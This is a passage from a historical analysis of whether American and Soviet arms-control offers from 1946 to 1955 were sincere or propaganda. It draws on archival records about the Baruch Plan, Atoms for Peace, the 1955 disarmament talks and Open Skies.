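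A private memorandum by John Hancock, one of Baruch's closest associates on the delegation, also concerns the penalties clause. It describes a conversation with Robert Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April. Hancock thought it would put "a lot of a strain on the moral fibre of America" to attack with atomic bombs because a foreign country had broken the rules. Ten weeks later, Baruch publicly demanded swift punishment that nobody could veto.

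The delegation may have been promising a punishment it did not believe in. But Hancock also recalled that before the war everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing and had failed to act. Someone with that memory would want the penalties fixed in advance, so that governments could not lose their nerve. On this reading, the clause that many regard as a trap came from a real worry about enforcement. The memorandum does not show whether Baruch shared that worry.

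The staff also seems to have taken the plan seriously after the Soviet Union rejected its main points. According to State Department records, Hancock met military advisers in August to go through practical problems. He asked whether they could work out exactly what the UN resolution meant by putting the atomic commission under the Security Council's direction on security matters. Staff who wanted only a refusal would have had little reason to do this work, though they could have kept working on the offer after their superiors had lost interest.

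Zaidi and Dafoe believe that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control, and that from then on it negotiated only for propaganda purposes. If they are right, the offer was propaganda almost from the day Baruch made it, though the government might still have honoured a Soviet acceptance.

An earlier American paper, written after the Moscow conference of December 1945 and included in the State Department's published records, gives a reason why the government might have wanted a real agreement. It observes that the American lead will wane and urges action under American leadership before other countries have atomic weapons of their own. A state about to lose its advantage can gain a great deal by trading it for a treaty. It can also gain by using the treaty to keep rivals from catching up, so the same reasoning would support either a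 fair agreement or a lopsided one.

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, dissented within the cabinet. He wrote to Truman on 23 July, two days before the second Bikini bomb test. In the letter, which the website History Matters reproduces, he was troubled by the growing belief that the United States could prevent another war only by arming "to the teeth". In a private note of 17 September, now at the Truman Library, the president recorded that everyone in the cabinet except Wallace had approved the instructions for Secretary of State Byrnes at the Paris peace talks. Wallace's dissent shows that a member of the government could see the danger of arming while negotiating. It is weaker evidence of what the government would have done, because he controlled neither the bombs nor the negotiations.

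The commission approved its report by ten votes to none. In his published letter accepting Baruch's resignation in January 1947, Truman called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". He gained this credit without giving up any bombs, but a sincere president would have claimed it too.

### Stalin and Molotov's cables

The Soviet delegation was also worried about how it looked. On 12 October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the delegation, complained to the foreign minister, Molotov, and to Lavrenti Beria, who ran the bomb project, that it was conducting a "passive defense". He argued that the delegation's position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification.

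On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". The next day Molotov told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly, and proposed a resolution with four points, none about inspection. On 7 November Molotov cabled Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for this omission. He suggested adding a fifth point calling for permanent international control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council's system. Stalin approved it two days later.

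The cables, which the Wilson Center published, are good evidence of why the fifth point appeared when it did. Molotov presented it to Stalin as an answer to criticism and did not argue that inspection would make the Soviet Union safer. The new point also left inspection within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

But the cables do not prove that the point about inspection was empty. Stalin's one comment was that inspection of arms reductions should be separate from inspection of atomic energy, because the first would be temporary and the second permanent. He would have had little need for this distinction if he regarded inspection as a slogan, though he might have wanted the slogan to survive scrutiny. In early December he accepted an American draft on arms reduction as the basis for a joint resolution, insisted on certain wording and advised Molotov against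 additions that would fail. The General Assembly's First Committee adopted the resolution unanimously on 14 December.

Sobolev's remarks to Lindsay are blunter than anything in the cables. According to Lindsay, Sobolev said that the Soviet Union was not interested in Baruch's proposals and wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. Lindsay reported this to Baruch on 21 October, a week before Stalin endorsed strict control in public. If the report is accurate, the public statement was mostly for show. But this is an American's account of a diplomat's remark, and Sobolev may have been describing the mood in Moscow, his instructions or his own irritation.

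Stalin's bomb programme continued at full speed throughout, which is stronger evidence than either source. By that measure the Soviet and American governments behaved alike, since each continued its bomb programme, kept the details secret and cared how its position looked abroad.

### How much weight private records can bear

Officials write more frankly when they expect no outsider to read their words, but they still write for an audience, so a secret memorandum cannot simply be treated as the truth behind a public speech. In his note on Wallace, Truman wrote twice in one sentence that Wallace had sent his letter at the president's request. Truman seems to have been preparing his side of a quarrel. Molotov was writing to a dictator who could have him shot, so he was unlikely to volunteer doubts.

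Private papers also omit what the writer and reader both take for granted. Stalin did not need to tell Molotov whether he would stop the bomb programme if the Americans accepted the Soviet terms, and the cables do not mention it. Gromyko was later certain that Stalin would not have stopped, but that is only a well-placed witness's opinion of Stalin's intentions.

Frank remarks can also be irrelevant to whether an offer was sincere. After Oppenheimer questioned the value of the Bikini tests, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" in a note to Acheson. Oppenheimer had shaped much of the control plan, but we can't tell from the insult whether Truman would have carried out the plan.

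In a large archive, a historian can usually find quotations to support either conclusion, that an offer was sincere or that it was propaganda. Conant wanted agreement and more bombs, Leahy wanted to keep the bomb until the peace treaties were settled, Wallace feared an arms race, and Hancock worried about enforcement. It is better to begin with the people who could have carried out the offer or stopped it, who in 1946 were mainly Truman, the military leaders who advised him and the senators who would have voted on a treaty. Their papers and laws suggest that they would have held on to the bombs for a long time after a Soviet acceptance, perhaps until they found a reason to keep them permanently. No paper shows any of them planning to accept Soviet concessions and then back out.

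The people judging the offer had none of this evidence. The government published Lindsay's account of his talk with Sobolev in 1972. The Joint Chiefs' final report on Bikini, which called for American atomic superiority and for authorizing the president to wage preventive war on states acquiring the bomb, stayed secret until 1975. Stalin and Molotov's cables appeared online in 2020. In the summer of 1946, the Soviet observers at Bikini could judge the Americans only by the published plan, the debates in Congress and the test explosions.

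## Atoms for Peace: mixed motives and a lasting agency

Eisenhower's offer of December 1953 is easier to judge than Baruch's, because governments took it up and the archives show how his staff put it together. The archives also show that propaganda was one of its purposes. C. D. Jackson, the president's adviser on psychological warfare, drafted the speech. Lewis Strauss, who worked out much of the plan behind it, thought any proposal should benefit the United States even if the Soviet Union turned it down. But the United States then spent nearly four years helping to set up the agency Eisenhower had described. This suggests that the offer was not empty, since an empty offer should have lapsed soon after the speech.

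### From Operation Candor to the United Nations

In April 1952 Truman appointed a panel, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, to rethink American disarmament policy. It reported in January 1953, the month Eisenhower took office. The panel no longer aimed to abolish atomic bombs. It feared a sudden attack that would cripple a whole country, which would take many bombs. Nuclear Policy 101's lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) quote the panel's guess that the Soviet Union might need as few as 600 bombs to destroy the American economy, a number it could have within a few years, or as many as 15,000. Smaller stockpiles could therefore make both countries safer even if neither disarmed completely.

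The panel's first recommendation was to tell the American public more, including how many weapons the government had and how fast the number was growing, according to Hewlett and Holl's official *History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. The panel also wanted the United States to leave the UN disarmament talks, which it considered hopeless and misleading. Eisenhower liked the idea of frankness, though he also valued secrecy as a way to keep the Soviets off balance. The project became Operation Candor, and Jackson, who had come to the White House from the Time-Life magazines, took charge of the speech that would launch it.

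*Candor And Korea*, by the historian Ira Chernus, describes Candor as psychological warfare on the home front. Officials wanted Americans to accept high taxes and an open-ended cold war without panicking or losing interest. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Sherman Adams, called the project "fiber-toughening for the long pull". When the Soviet premier announced in August 1953 that his country had the hydrogen bomb, Norberg suggested using the news to advertise American science and industry (*Project Candor Adviser Proposes Using Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Claims*, 1953).

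Jackson's drafts failed because they were all gruesome accounts of destruction that offered no hope. He then planned seven television programmes, but the idea leaked to the press in September, while officials were publicly contradicting one another about the Soviet bomb. By October the newspapers had concluded that Candor was dead.

Eisenhower had meanwhile thought of something hopeful to propose. On 10 September he asked his national security aide, Robert Cutler, to pass on an idea from his August holiday. He suggested that the two powers each give the United Nations "X Kilograms of fissionable material" for peaceful uses. The State Department's records collection *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy* includes Cutler's memorandum to Strauss, who had become chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that summer.

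Strauss asked what good the contributions would do if both countries kept large amounts of material in weapons, and how anyone would protect the contributions from an aggressor. He replied on 17 September that the idea deserved more study but was impractical for the moment, because nobody in Washington knew how much material the Soviets had (Strauss, 1953, *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*).

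He soon warmed to it and worked out a version over breakfasts with Jackson, so the effort was named Project Wheaties. In Strauss's plan, all uranium and thorium mines would close for ten years. Each country would shut all but one of its plutonium reactors and use the remaining one to make isotopes for research. Every nuclear power would give a fixed amount of fissile material each month to a world authority, which would store it as a weak solution in underground tanks, perhaps on Ascension Island in the South Atlantic. A thief would need a supertanker full of the liquid to make one bomb.

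Strauss assumed that no known method could enforce an agreement with Moscow, so any plan had to be "clearly and unequivocally advantageous" to the United States and could not depend on continued Soviet good faith. He also expected it to win over small neutral countries and "plain people". This fits the idea of positioning, since he was designing an offer that would benefit the United States if Moscow refused, but he also wanted one that the United States could safely carry out if Moscow accepted.

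Jackson read a second draft of the UN speech aloud to the president on 6 November. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, and his deputy attacked the fifth draft at the end of November, and Jackson wrote a sixth. Eisenhower then took it to a conference in Bermuda, where Winston Churchill approved it with small changes, although his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, predicted that the pool of material would be hard to set up. The president's party was still editing the speech on the flight to New York and printed copies on board. Oppenheimer had no part in these last stages. On 3 December, after a former congressional aide accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, Eisenhower ordered "a blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information.

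By then the plan no longer called for closing mines and reactors. Strauss's version would have stopped both countries from making more bomb material, while under the plan in the speech both would contribute some material and go on producing as much as they liked.

### Equal amounts and unequal sacrifices

According to *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program*, Eisenhower's suggestion of 10 September was attractive because it would set the Soviet Union back much more than the United States, although it sounds fair because each side would give the same number of kilograms of fissile material. The United States had far more material and more plants to make it, so it could contribute heavily and stay ahead. The Soviet Union would lose so much that it might never have enough bombs for a crippling attack.

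Suppose the leading country has 5,000 kilograms of fissile material, its rival has 500, and a bomb takes 5 kilograms. Suppose also that crippling either country would take 75 bombs. The table compares a deal in which each country gives 200 kilograms with one in which each gives a fifth of its stock.

| | Bombs the leader could make | Bombs the rival could make |
|---|---|---|
| Before any contribution | 1,000 | 100 |
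| After each gives 200 kilograms | 960 | 60 |
| After each gives a fifth of its stock | 800 | 80 |

If both give up the same amount of material, the leader loses 4 percent of its potential bombs and the rival loses 40 percent. The leader's advantage grows from 10:1 to 16:1, and the rival can no longer cripple it. If both give up the same share, the advantage stays at 10:1 and each can still cripple the other. Equal amounts would also take the rival longer to replace. If the leader makes 1,000 kilograms a year and the rival makes 100, the leader replaces its 200 kilograms in about ten weeks, while the rival needs two years.

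A rival may refuse such a deal even if it has no objection to disarmament. The leader has good reason to carry out its side, since the deal would increase its lead.

The scheme had a weakness even from the American point of view, because the first contributions were to be too small to make much difference to what either country could do in a war. Moscow would have found it hard to accept contributions large enough to matter. Strauss had also warned the president that if the Soviets perfected the hydrogen bomb, the pool would not delay a crippling attack by much, because hydrogen bombs need much less fissile material for the same explosive power.

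Eisenhower also did not publicly ask for equal amounts. He left the ratio to private talks, so the Soviets could have demanded a proportional deal. How the Americans would have answered is unknown, but their other proposals suggest that they would have resisted. A later American plan would have halted production of fissile material for weapons in both countries. Dulles, the secretary of state, told Congress in 1956 that both proposals were attractive mainly because they would help keep the Soviets from building a stockpile large enough for a devastating attack. A Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked why his country should accept a halt when the Americans had been producing "for five years longer", according to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*. In 1960 Eisenhower and Christian Herter, Dulles's successor, argued for the halt partly because it would preserve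 the American lead.

### What governments made of the proposal

In January 1954 Dulles gave the Soviet ambassador a note on how to proceed, and in March the Americans sent Moscow an outline of the agency. Soviet officials asked how the United States could expect to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by spreading reactors, which also make plutonium.

This was a serious objection. Strauss and Eisenhower had found a way to stop anyone turning the contributed material into bombs, but they had not considered the plutonium that the new power stations would make. Robert Bowie, who ran the State Department's planning staff, led a study that recommended international fuel centres, so that developing countries would not have to enrich uranium or extract plutonium themselves. Only four countries then knew how to do either, and the agency that would run the centres did not exist.

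The Americans went ahead anyway. Eisenhower had told a press conference in December 1953 that he would keep working for international control even if the Soviet Union rejected his proposals, according to *Atom Secrets Exchange* (1953), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Early in 1954 he asked Congress to loosen the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which had barred sharing industrial knowledge even with Britain, and he signed a new law in August. The new law is better evidence of sincerity than the speech, because it needed the votes of legislators who could have stopped the programme.

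In November 1954 a UN committee approved the plan for an agency by sixty votes to none. Time reported that the United States had pledged 220 pounds (about 100 kilograms) of fissile material and Britain 44 pounds. The Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, voted in favour but said that he was approving only the idea and that the programme had "serious shortcomings". Sobolev had told Baruch's aide in 1946 that his government was not interested in the American proposals.

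*The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* explains that Moscow joined despite its doubts because Soviet leaders expected the agency to give them political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful use of atomic energy worldwide. They were also competing with the Americans for the goodwill of developing countries.

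This competition soon overrode the Soviet worry about plutonium. In 1955 governments met in Geneva to exchange civilian atomic technology. The Americans brought a small research reactor, and the French explained how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The following year the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, proposed that countries receiving the agency's help with power reactors hand over their used fuel for safekeeping. His proposal directly answered the question Soviet officials had asked in 1954. India objected, and the Soviet Union sided with India. When the talks stalled, Washington told Wadsworth to give way.

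The Soviets had raised a sound objection but then opposed the remedy, which the Americans had found and then dropped. Neither government thought the danger serious enough to justify annoying the countries it was courting. The lecture notes give further reasons for the American decision. Eisenhower wanted to keep up the momentum of his proposal, he needed an agency that could one day check a halt in the production of bomb material, and he doubted that nuclear power would pay for at least another decade. He also worried much more about a large Soviet arsenal than about small new ones elsewhere.

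Despite his doubt about nuclear power, he said in the speech that peaceful atomic power "is here—now—today". He probably meant to carry out the offer but exaggerated its benefits, as sellers often do.

The agency was founded in 1957, and its first director general was Sterling Cole, an American congressman who had called for spending ten billion dollars on air defence after the Soviet test of 1953. Some delegates worried that his election would make the Soviets uncooperative. Others were unsure what the agency was for, since the United States was already dealing directly with friendly countries.

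Under the new law, the United States signed cooperation agreements with many countries and supplied them directly. In one statement, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Eisenhower made 29,800 kilograms of uranium-235 available for sale or lease abroad. The United States offered the agency 5,000 kilograms. Customers that bought from the United States depended on it, and American officials set the conditions rather than an international staff. The shared pool that Eisenhower had proposed never took shape. The agency's main work became the safeguards it applies today.

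The early safeguards were weak. American experts told Congress in 1957 and 1958 that no procedure could prevent all diversion of material, and that the agency would probably detect a diversion only after it had happened. Even under strict inspection, as much as 10 percent of fuel production could go unaccounted for. A plant that handled 1,000 kilograms a year could be missing 100 kilograms with no sign of theft.

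### Peace plan or psychological strategy

Historians disagree about what Eisenhower was trying to do. His biographer Stephen Ambrose considered Atoms for Peace the most serious offer on the arms race that any American president had made, and thought its great merit was that the Soviets could accept it. Earlier American plans had required inspection inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow was sure to refuse. Atoms for Peace had no such requirement, so it lacked what Nogee called a "joker".

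Hewlett and Holl also think Eisenhower was sincere. They date his concern to November 1952, when an official showed the president-elect a secret report on the first test of a hydrogen device. He said there was no need to build enough destructive power "to destroy everything". In their account, he wanted to approach disarmament in small steps that the public could understand, and he kept looking for a way to speak about the danger after his staff's plans collapsed. But they doubt whether atomic energy, which had made governments distrust each other, could bring them together, and whether nuclear power was as close as he thought.

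Martin Medhurst, a scholar of presidential rhetoric, reads the speech as Cold War persuasion, carefully designed to win a psychological victory over the Soviet Union. Kenneth Osgood, a historian of American propaganda, finds the same purpose in Eisenhower's other public offers, including Open Skies, his 1955 proposal for aerial inspection. Chernus adds that in March 1953, months before the speech, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboos on using atomic weapons. That spring the administration also decided not to make any serious disarmament proposals, and Chernus concludes that Candor had nothing to do with arms control.

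The weak point in Chernus's case is timing. His evidence shows what Candor was for until the summer of 1953, but Eisenhower thought of the pool in August and had it passed on in September. He could have changed his mind by then, especially as the Soviet test came in the same weeks. His idea went to Jackson, who was still trying to rescue his speech and added the new proposal after the grim statistics from the old drafts. So the speech grew out of a propaganda campaign, but the offer in it originated outside that campaign.

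Ambrose's case has a different weakness. An offer without inspection is easier for a rival to accept, but it is also easier to make, because it requires so little of the offerer. Strauss left out inspection because he thought enforcement was impossible and wanted a plan that did not depend on it. The absence of a joker is good evidence that the Americans were willing to have their offer accepted, but much weaker evidence of how far they would have gone afterwards.

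The offer could be sincere even if the United States wanted the psychological victory that Medhurst and Osgood describe, because that wish and the wish for an agency supported each other. A working agency that handed out American uranium and trained foreign scientists would be better propaganda than any speech, and a failed one would be an embarrassment. The lecture notes describe the proposal as a win for the United States whatever the Soviets did, which explains why officials hostile to Moscow backed it and did not abandon it when Moscow turned out to be interested.

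In a memorandum to Jackson on 31 December, Eisenhower (1953) said he wanted to begin at once on Jackson's recommendations for following up the speech, provided that Dulles and Strauss agreed. Jackson, who was in charge of the propaganda, was therefore also pressing for the plan to go ahead. If a government's propaganda specialist loses interest right after the speech, the government is more likely to have made the offer only as propaganda.

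### How public words can bind the speaker

Someone who makes an offer to win applause may find it awkward to withdraw. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment and used it to explain the European Union's decision to admit the countries of central and eastern Europe. Some member governments expected to lose money or influence from enlargement. But western European governments had said for decades that their community was open to all of Europe's democracies, and the applicants and their supporters kept reminding them. The reluctant governments could not refuse without looking like hypocrites, so they went along.

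The mechanism begins when a government publicly justifies itself by a principle that it finds useful. Others then use the principle to ask for something that the government does not want to give. The government complies because the damage to its reputation from contradicting itself would be worse than complying. Like the hand-tying that Fearon described, this works only before an audience whose opinion the government cares about, but here the government may not have intended to tie its hands.

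Suppose a country would gain *V* from an agency, would pay *K* to build it, and would lose *R* in reputation by backing out after a speech. It will build the agency if

*V* + *R* > *K*.

If *V* is 1, *K* is 4 and *R* is 5, the country builds the agency only because of the speech. If *V* is 6 instead, it would have built the agency anyway. The agency's existence therefore does not show which kind of country made the offer.

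An offerer's response to a good excuse to stop is more informative, because an excuse lowers *R*. A trapped government should take the excuse, while a willing one should carry on. The United States had a good excuse in the spring of 1954, when Soviet officials were sceptical and were raising a problem that nobody had solved. Eisenhower could have blamed Moscow and kept the credit for his offer. He continued, which suggests that he wanted the agency for its own sake, or at least for the influence it would bring.

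Entrapment better explains the later American retreat over used fuel. By 1956, if the talks had failed, Eisenhower's own proposal would have failed with them, and the countries objecting to Wadsworth's clause were the ones Eisenhower had promised to help in his speech. His public commitment made the agency more likely to be created but weakened its controls. Observers should expect publicity to hold a government to the parts of its offer that the audience wanted, which in this case meant reactors.

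The Soviet government was in a similar position. Eisenhower had offered electricity to poor countries, and world opinion was so favourable that rejecting the plan outright would have lost Moscow friends. Moscow could criticise the plan more easily than vote against it, and Sobolev voted for a programme that he called seriously deficient.

A public promise binds a speaker only as far as it is specific. Eisenhower proposed a particular agency under the UN, and anyone could see whether it existed. *Atoms for Peace Speech* (Eisenhower, 1953) also called on governments to contribute material "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence", but it gave no figure or date, so nobody could accuse the United States of breaking that promise by selling its uranium directly. The agency survived and the pool of contributed material did not, which is what one would expect if the speech had committed Eisenhower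 only to the agency.

### What the offer left alone

A memorandum Bowie wrote three weeks after the speech is a convenient measure of how much Eisenhower had offered. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Bowie)*, Bowie (1953) wrote that a complete plan for atomic control would have to cover the production, storage and custody of atomic material, its use for military or peaceful purposes, and the risk of secret production outside the known plants.

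The agency proposed in 1953 would have had custody of whatever material the powers chose to give it and some say over how other countries used that material. Even if Moscow had accepted the proposal immediately and both governments had contributed faithfully, the mines, the enrichment plants, the reactors that made plutonium and all the bombs would have stayed under national control.

American military policy did not change either. On 7 January 1954, a month after the speech, Eisenhower told Congress that the country would keep "a massive capability to strike back", according to the National Park Service. On 1 March the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, and the fallout reached people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Eighteen days later, the United States sent Moscow its outline of the agency for peaceful uses of atomic energy.

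American arms production during the talks on Baruch's plan raised doubts because he had offered to give up the bomb. Eisenhower made no such offer in 1953. He told the General Assembly that the United States had a "great quantitative advantage" and did not propose to surrender it. A Soviet official could correctly complain that the Americans went on arming, but could not fairly call it a broken promise.

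The United States meant to build the agency. It changed its law, pledged material before Moscow had agreed to anything, continued when it had an excuse to stop, and gave up a clause it wanted so that the Statute could be agreed. There is no comparable evidence that it meant to give up its lead. Strauss insisted on an agreement that favored the United States, the proposed contributions would have hurt the Soviets more than the Americans, and the later halt in production would have kept the Americans ahead.

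The two intentions are easy to confuse because Eisenhower combined them in his speech. He first described the destruction that the arsenals could cause, then proposed an agency, so a listener could conclude that the agency would reduce the danger. He did say that the contributions would begin to diminish the destructive power of the world's stockpiles. But that was true only if contributions exceeded production, and the United States was expanding its plants. The 100 kilograms it pledged in 1954 would have made a few bombs, and it was adding far more than that to its arsenal each year.

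## How an offerer answers acceptance or a counteroffer

When a rival accepts an offer, the offerer has to carry out the terms, bargain over them or back away. Other evidence can only support a guess about what the offerer would do. The Soviet Union eventually accepted the international atomic energy agency that Eisenhower had proposed, and the United States went on to help build it.

A counteroffer tests an offerer's sincerity less well than full acceptance does, because a sincere offerer has committed itself only to its own terms and may refuse any others. Partial acceptance falls between the two, because the offerer can no longer blame disagreement over the accepted clauses for the lack of a deal, and has to say what else it wants.

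### The autumn of 1946

The Soviet Union never accepted the American proposals that Baruch presented. Gromyko said it could not accept them "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to the Department of Energy. A more specific counterproposal came from inside the American cabinet.

In his letter to Truman of 23 July, Henry Wallace objected that the order of steps let the United States decide when to share its knowledge and destroy its bombs. He wanted Washington to commit to doing so on a set date or after other countries had taken specified actions, and he expected that the Russians would then negotiate seriously. He also thought the quarrel over the veto was irrelevant.

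The letter became public in September, days after Wallace criticised American policy toward Moscow in a speech in New York. Truman dismissed him on 20 September, and Baruch accused him of misdescribing the plan. According to the Department of Energy, American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the international authority or the order of steps. The plan had not changed on either of those two points when the commission voted on 31 December.

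This refusal to improve the offer does not show that the Americans would have withdrawn it. They also had some reason to think that concessions would be wasted. In November the American embassy in Moscow saw no sign that the Soviets would abandon their "own gigantic atomic research project".

But Gromyko could have asked for Wallace's change himself, by accepting the authority and the uranium survey on condition that Washington name a date for ending bomb production. Truman would then have had to name a date or explain publicly why he would not. Gromyko instead rejected every part of the plan, so Truman did not have to do either.

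### The Soviet move of 10 May 1955

In 1955 Moscow accepted much of a Western position on disarmament. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada were discussing a general disarmament treaty in a closed UN subcommittee. The Western plan called for cuts in armies and then the elimination of nuclear weapons, and on 10 May the Soviet delegation adopted three of its main points. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) compares the two sides' positions in detail.

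| Question | Western position | Soviet position in March | Soviet position on 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of armies | 1 to 1.5 million for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France | A cut of one third for all five | Western |
| Ban on nuclear weapons | At the end of the cuts in armies, or, in an April compromise, when they were three quarters complete | Halfway through the cuts | Western |
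| Control body | One, with growing powers | A temporary one, then a permanent one | Western |
| Start of each new stage | When the control body was ready | On a fixed timetable | Unchanged |
| Inspectors' access | Wherever their duties required | To an agreed list of sites | Unchanged |

The French delegate, Jules Moch, said the Soviet offer looked "too good to be true". The American delegate, James Wadsworth, said he was gratified that the Soviet Union had largely accepted concepts the West had long proposed. On 18 May the Western majority adjourned the subcommittee until after a summit meeting in July, over Soviet protests.

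American leaders were less pleased in private. On 19 May Dulles told the National Security Council that the Soviets had moved a long way toward the British and French position without realizing how far that position was from the American one. Eisenhower did not know what the difference was either, according to Bowen, and Harold Stassen, his special assistant for disarmament, had to explain it.

A week later, Stassen presented the Council with a new policy under which the United States would stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower broadly agreed that a ban offered little hope of removing the danger. He worried that if the Russians learned what the Americans were considering, they would use it to press for further concessions.

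At the July summit in Geneva, the American delegation kept any mention of banning the bomb out of the agreed instructions for later talks. Dulles told the National Security Council afterwards that the delegation had done so "without public notice", and that there was now time to prepare public opinion (State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1955).

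On the eve of the next round of talks, Moscow radio argued that the Soviet Union had accepted British and French proposals and was entitled to expect a Western step in return, according to a newspaper report, *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control*. Stassen had already told a Soviet diplomat on 25 August that the United States considered its earlier positions "reserved and inactive", meaning it neither withdrew nor reaffirmed them (State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955* (1955)). He announced the reservation in the subcommittee on 6 September.

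Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes from declassified American documents that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms in May, but that the United States did not want an agreement. He puts this in terms of game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to arm while the other disarms, but would rather both disarm than both arm. Strategies such as tit for tat, which repays each move in kind, can lead such players to cooperate. In Deadlock, at least one player would rather both arm than both disarm. Reassurance does not help, because that player's offers of agreement are insincere and it does not want the agreement even if the other side is certain to keep it.

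The American retreat has a reasonable defence. Nobody could be sure of finding bombs that a country had already built and hidden, as the Soviets admitted in their proposal of 10 May. Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary, cited this admission at a foreign ministers' meeting that autumn. He argued that a slight margin of error or deception could be decisive with nuclear weapons, so a ban without effective control would create a false sense of security (State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*).

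However, Clemens and Griffiths note that Western governments had insisted for years that stockpiles could be hidden. They had proposed to eliminate nuclear weapons anyway, and the United States raised its reservation only after Moscow had agreed to their timing. Stassen cited the changing technology, and growing stockpiles had made the existing problem worse.

The order of events is a better defence. Eisenhower decided to appoint Stassen to review disarmament policy after a meeting in February, three months before the Soviet move. Stassen recalls in an interview (Eisenhower Library, *Mr. Harold Stassen*, 1977) that the departments had been deadlocked over the subject since early in the administration. The United States may therefore have been defending positions in the subcommittee that nobody in Washington had recently decided to honour. That is less cynical than setting a trap, but a rival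 that accepted would have been just as disappointed.

The Soviet acceptance was also incomplete. Moscow had not agreed to let inspectors go where they needed to, and it still wanted the Security Council, with its veto, to deal with violations. When a member of Parliament asked what gap remained, Macmillan answered that the Soviet government had "never accepted control" (Hansard (1955)). The following year, a British delegate complained that Moscow had also retreated from its own earlier positions (United Nations (1956)). At the summit, for example, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, added a limit of 200,000 men on the armies of smaller powers, which would have blocked West Germany's plan for 500,000.

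These gaps would explain hard bargaining over inspection, but they do not explain why the Americans placed a reservation on the points that Moscow had accepted. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, listed the affected policies in December as cuts in conventional arms, the prohibition and reduction of nuclear weapons, and the staging of disarmament. In *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, he urged Stassen to lift the reservation because it was clumsy and damaging, and added that "we can get the same results" without it. He objected to how the retreat looked but did not object to the freedom it gave Washington.

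### Open Skies

Eisenhower made a new offer at the summit on 21 July, after the Soviet move and before the American reservation. He proposed that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air, a plan that became known as Open Skies.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower over the buffet that his proposal was mainly propaganda, and asked him to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May instead. That plan would have put observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to give warning of an attack. Eisenhower replied that he would take the Soviet plan if the Soviets took his. He later told the National Security Council that Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out". The next day Khrushchev remarked that some people at conferences made proposals knowing that the other side would refuse.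 Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal."

Khrushchev's suspicion was partly right. According to *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, an article on the History channel's website, Eisenhower later said he had known the Soviets would never accept, and he thought their refusal would make them look like the main obstacle to arms control. Bowen finds that Dulles was sceptical at first but warmed to the plan when he saw the public reaction and realized that Moscow would probably reject it.

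Lodge's August letter to Stassen combined positioning with the hope of agreement. He wrote that they must "worry" the proposal "like a dog with a bone", and must not let the Russians change the subject or the allies wriggle away. He also thought that world opinion, applied skilfully, would bring the Soviets to agree.

Even if Eisenhower expected a refusal, his reply at the buffet is evidence that he meant the offer. He said he would accept the Soviet plan as well as his own, and he said it in private, where it won him no votes or headlines. Acceptance would also have suited the United States. Soviet military sites were much better hidden than American ones, so American pilots stood to learn far more. Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed disarmament talks but came to support Open Skies as a way to collect intelligence.

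The plan might still have been hard to carry out. William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, imagined hundreds of Soviet planes over the United States dropping nuclear bombs at the same moment. Dulles answered that the plan would need relatively few planes. Stassen's staff worked out how to combine the flights with the Soviet observation posts and estimated that this might take 20,000 to 30,000 observers, far more than Lodge had expected.

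Moscow came closest to accepting aerial inspection in November 1955. Dulles reported a Soviet remark that aerial inspection alone would be frightening rather than reassuring, but that Moscow might accept it as part of a comprehensive disarmament plan (State Department's *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*). He noted that the Soviets had never before accepted aerial inspection on any terms. But the United States had placed a reservation on its own comprehensive disarmament positions two months earlier, so it was in no position to pursue the suggestion.

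President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and on 24 March 1992 NATO countries, Russia and other states signed the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed unarmed observation flights over all their territory. It came into force in 2002. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The treaty shows that governments could carry out such a scheme, but it is little evidence of whether Eisenhower's government would have done so, since the Soviet Union no longer existed by 1992.

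### The zero option

On 18 November 1981, President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel NATO's 1979 plan to deploy 572 American intermediate-range missiles in Europe if Moscow gave up its own missiles of that class (*Reagan's Zero Option*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The Soviet Union had about 1,100 such missiles in place, while the American ones did not yet exist.

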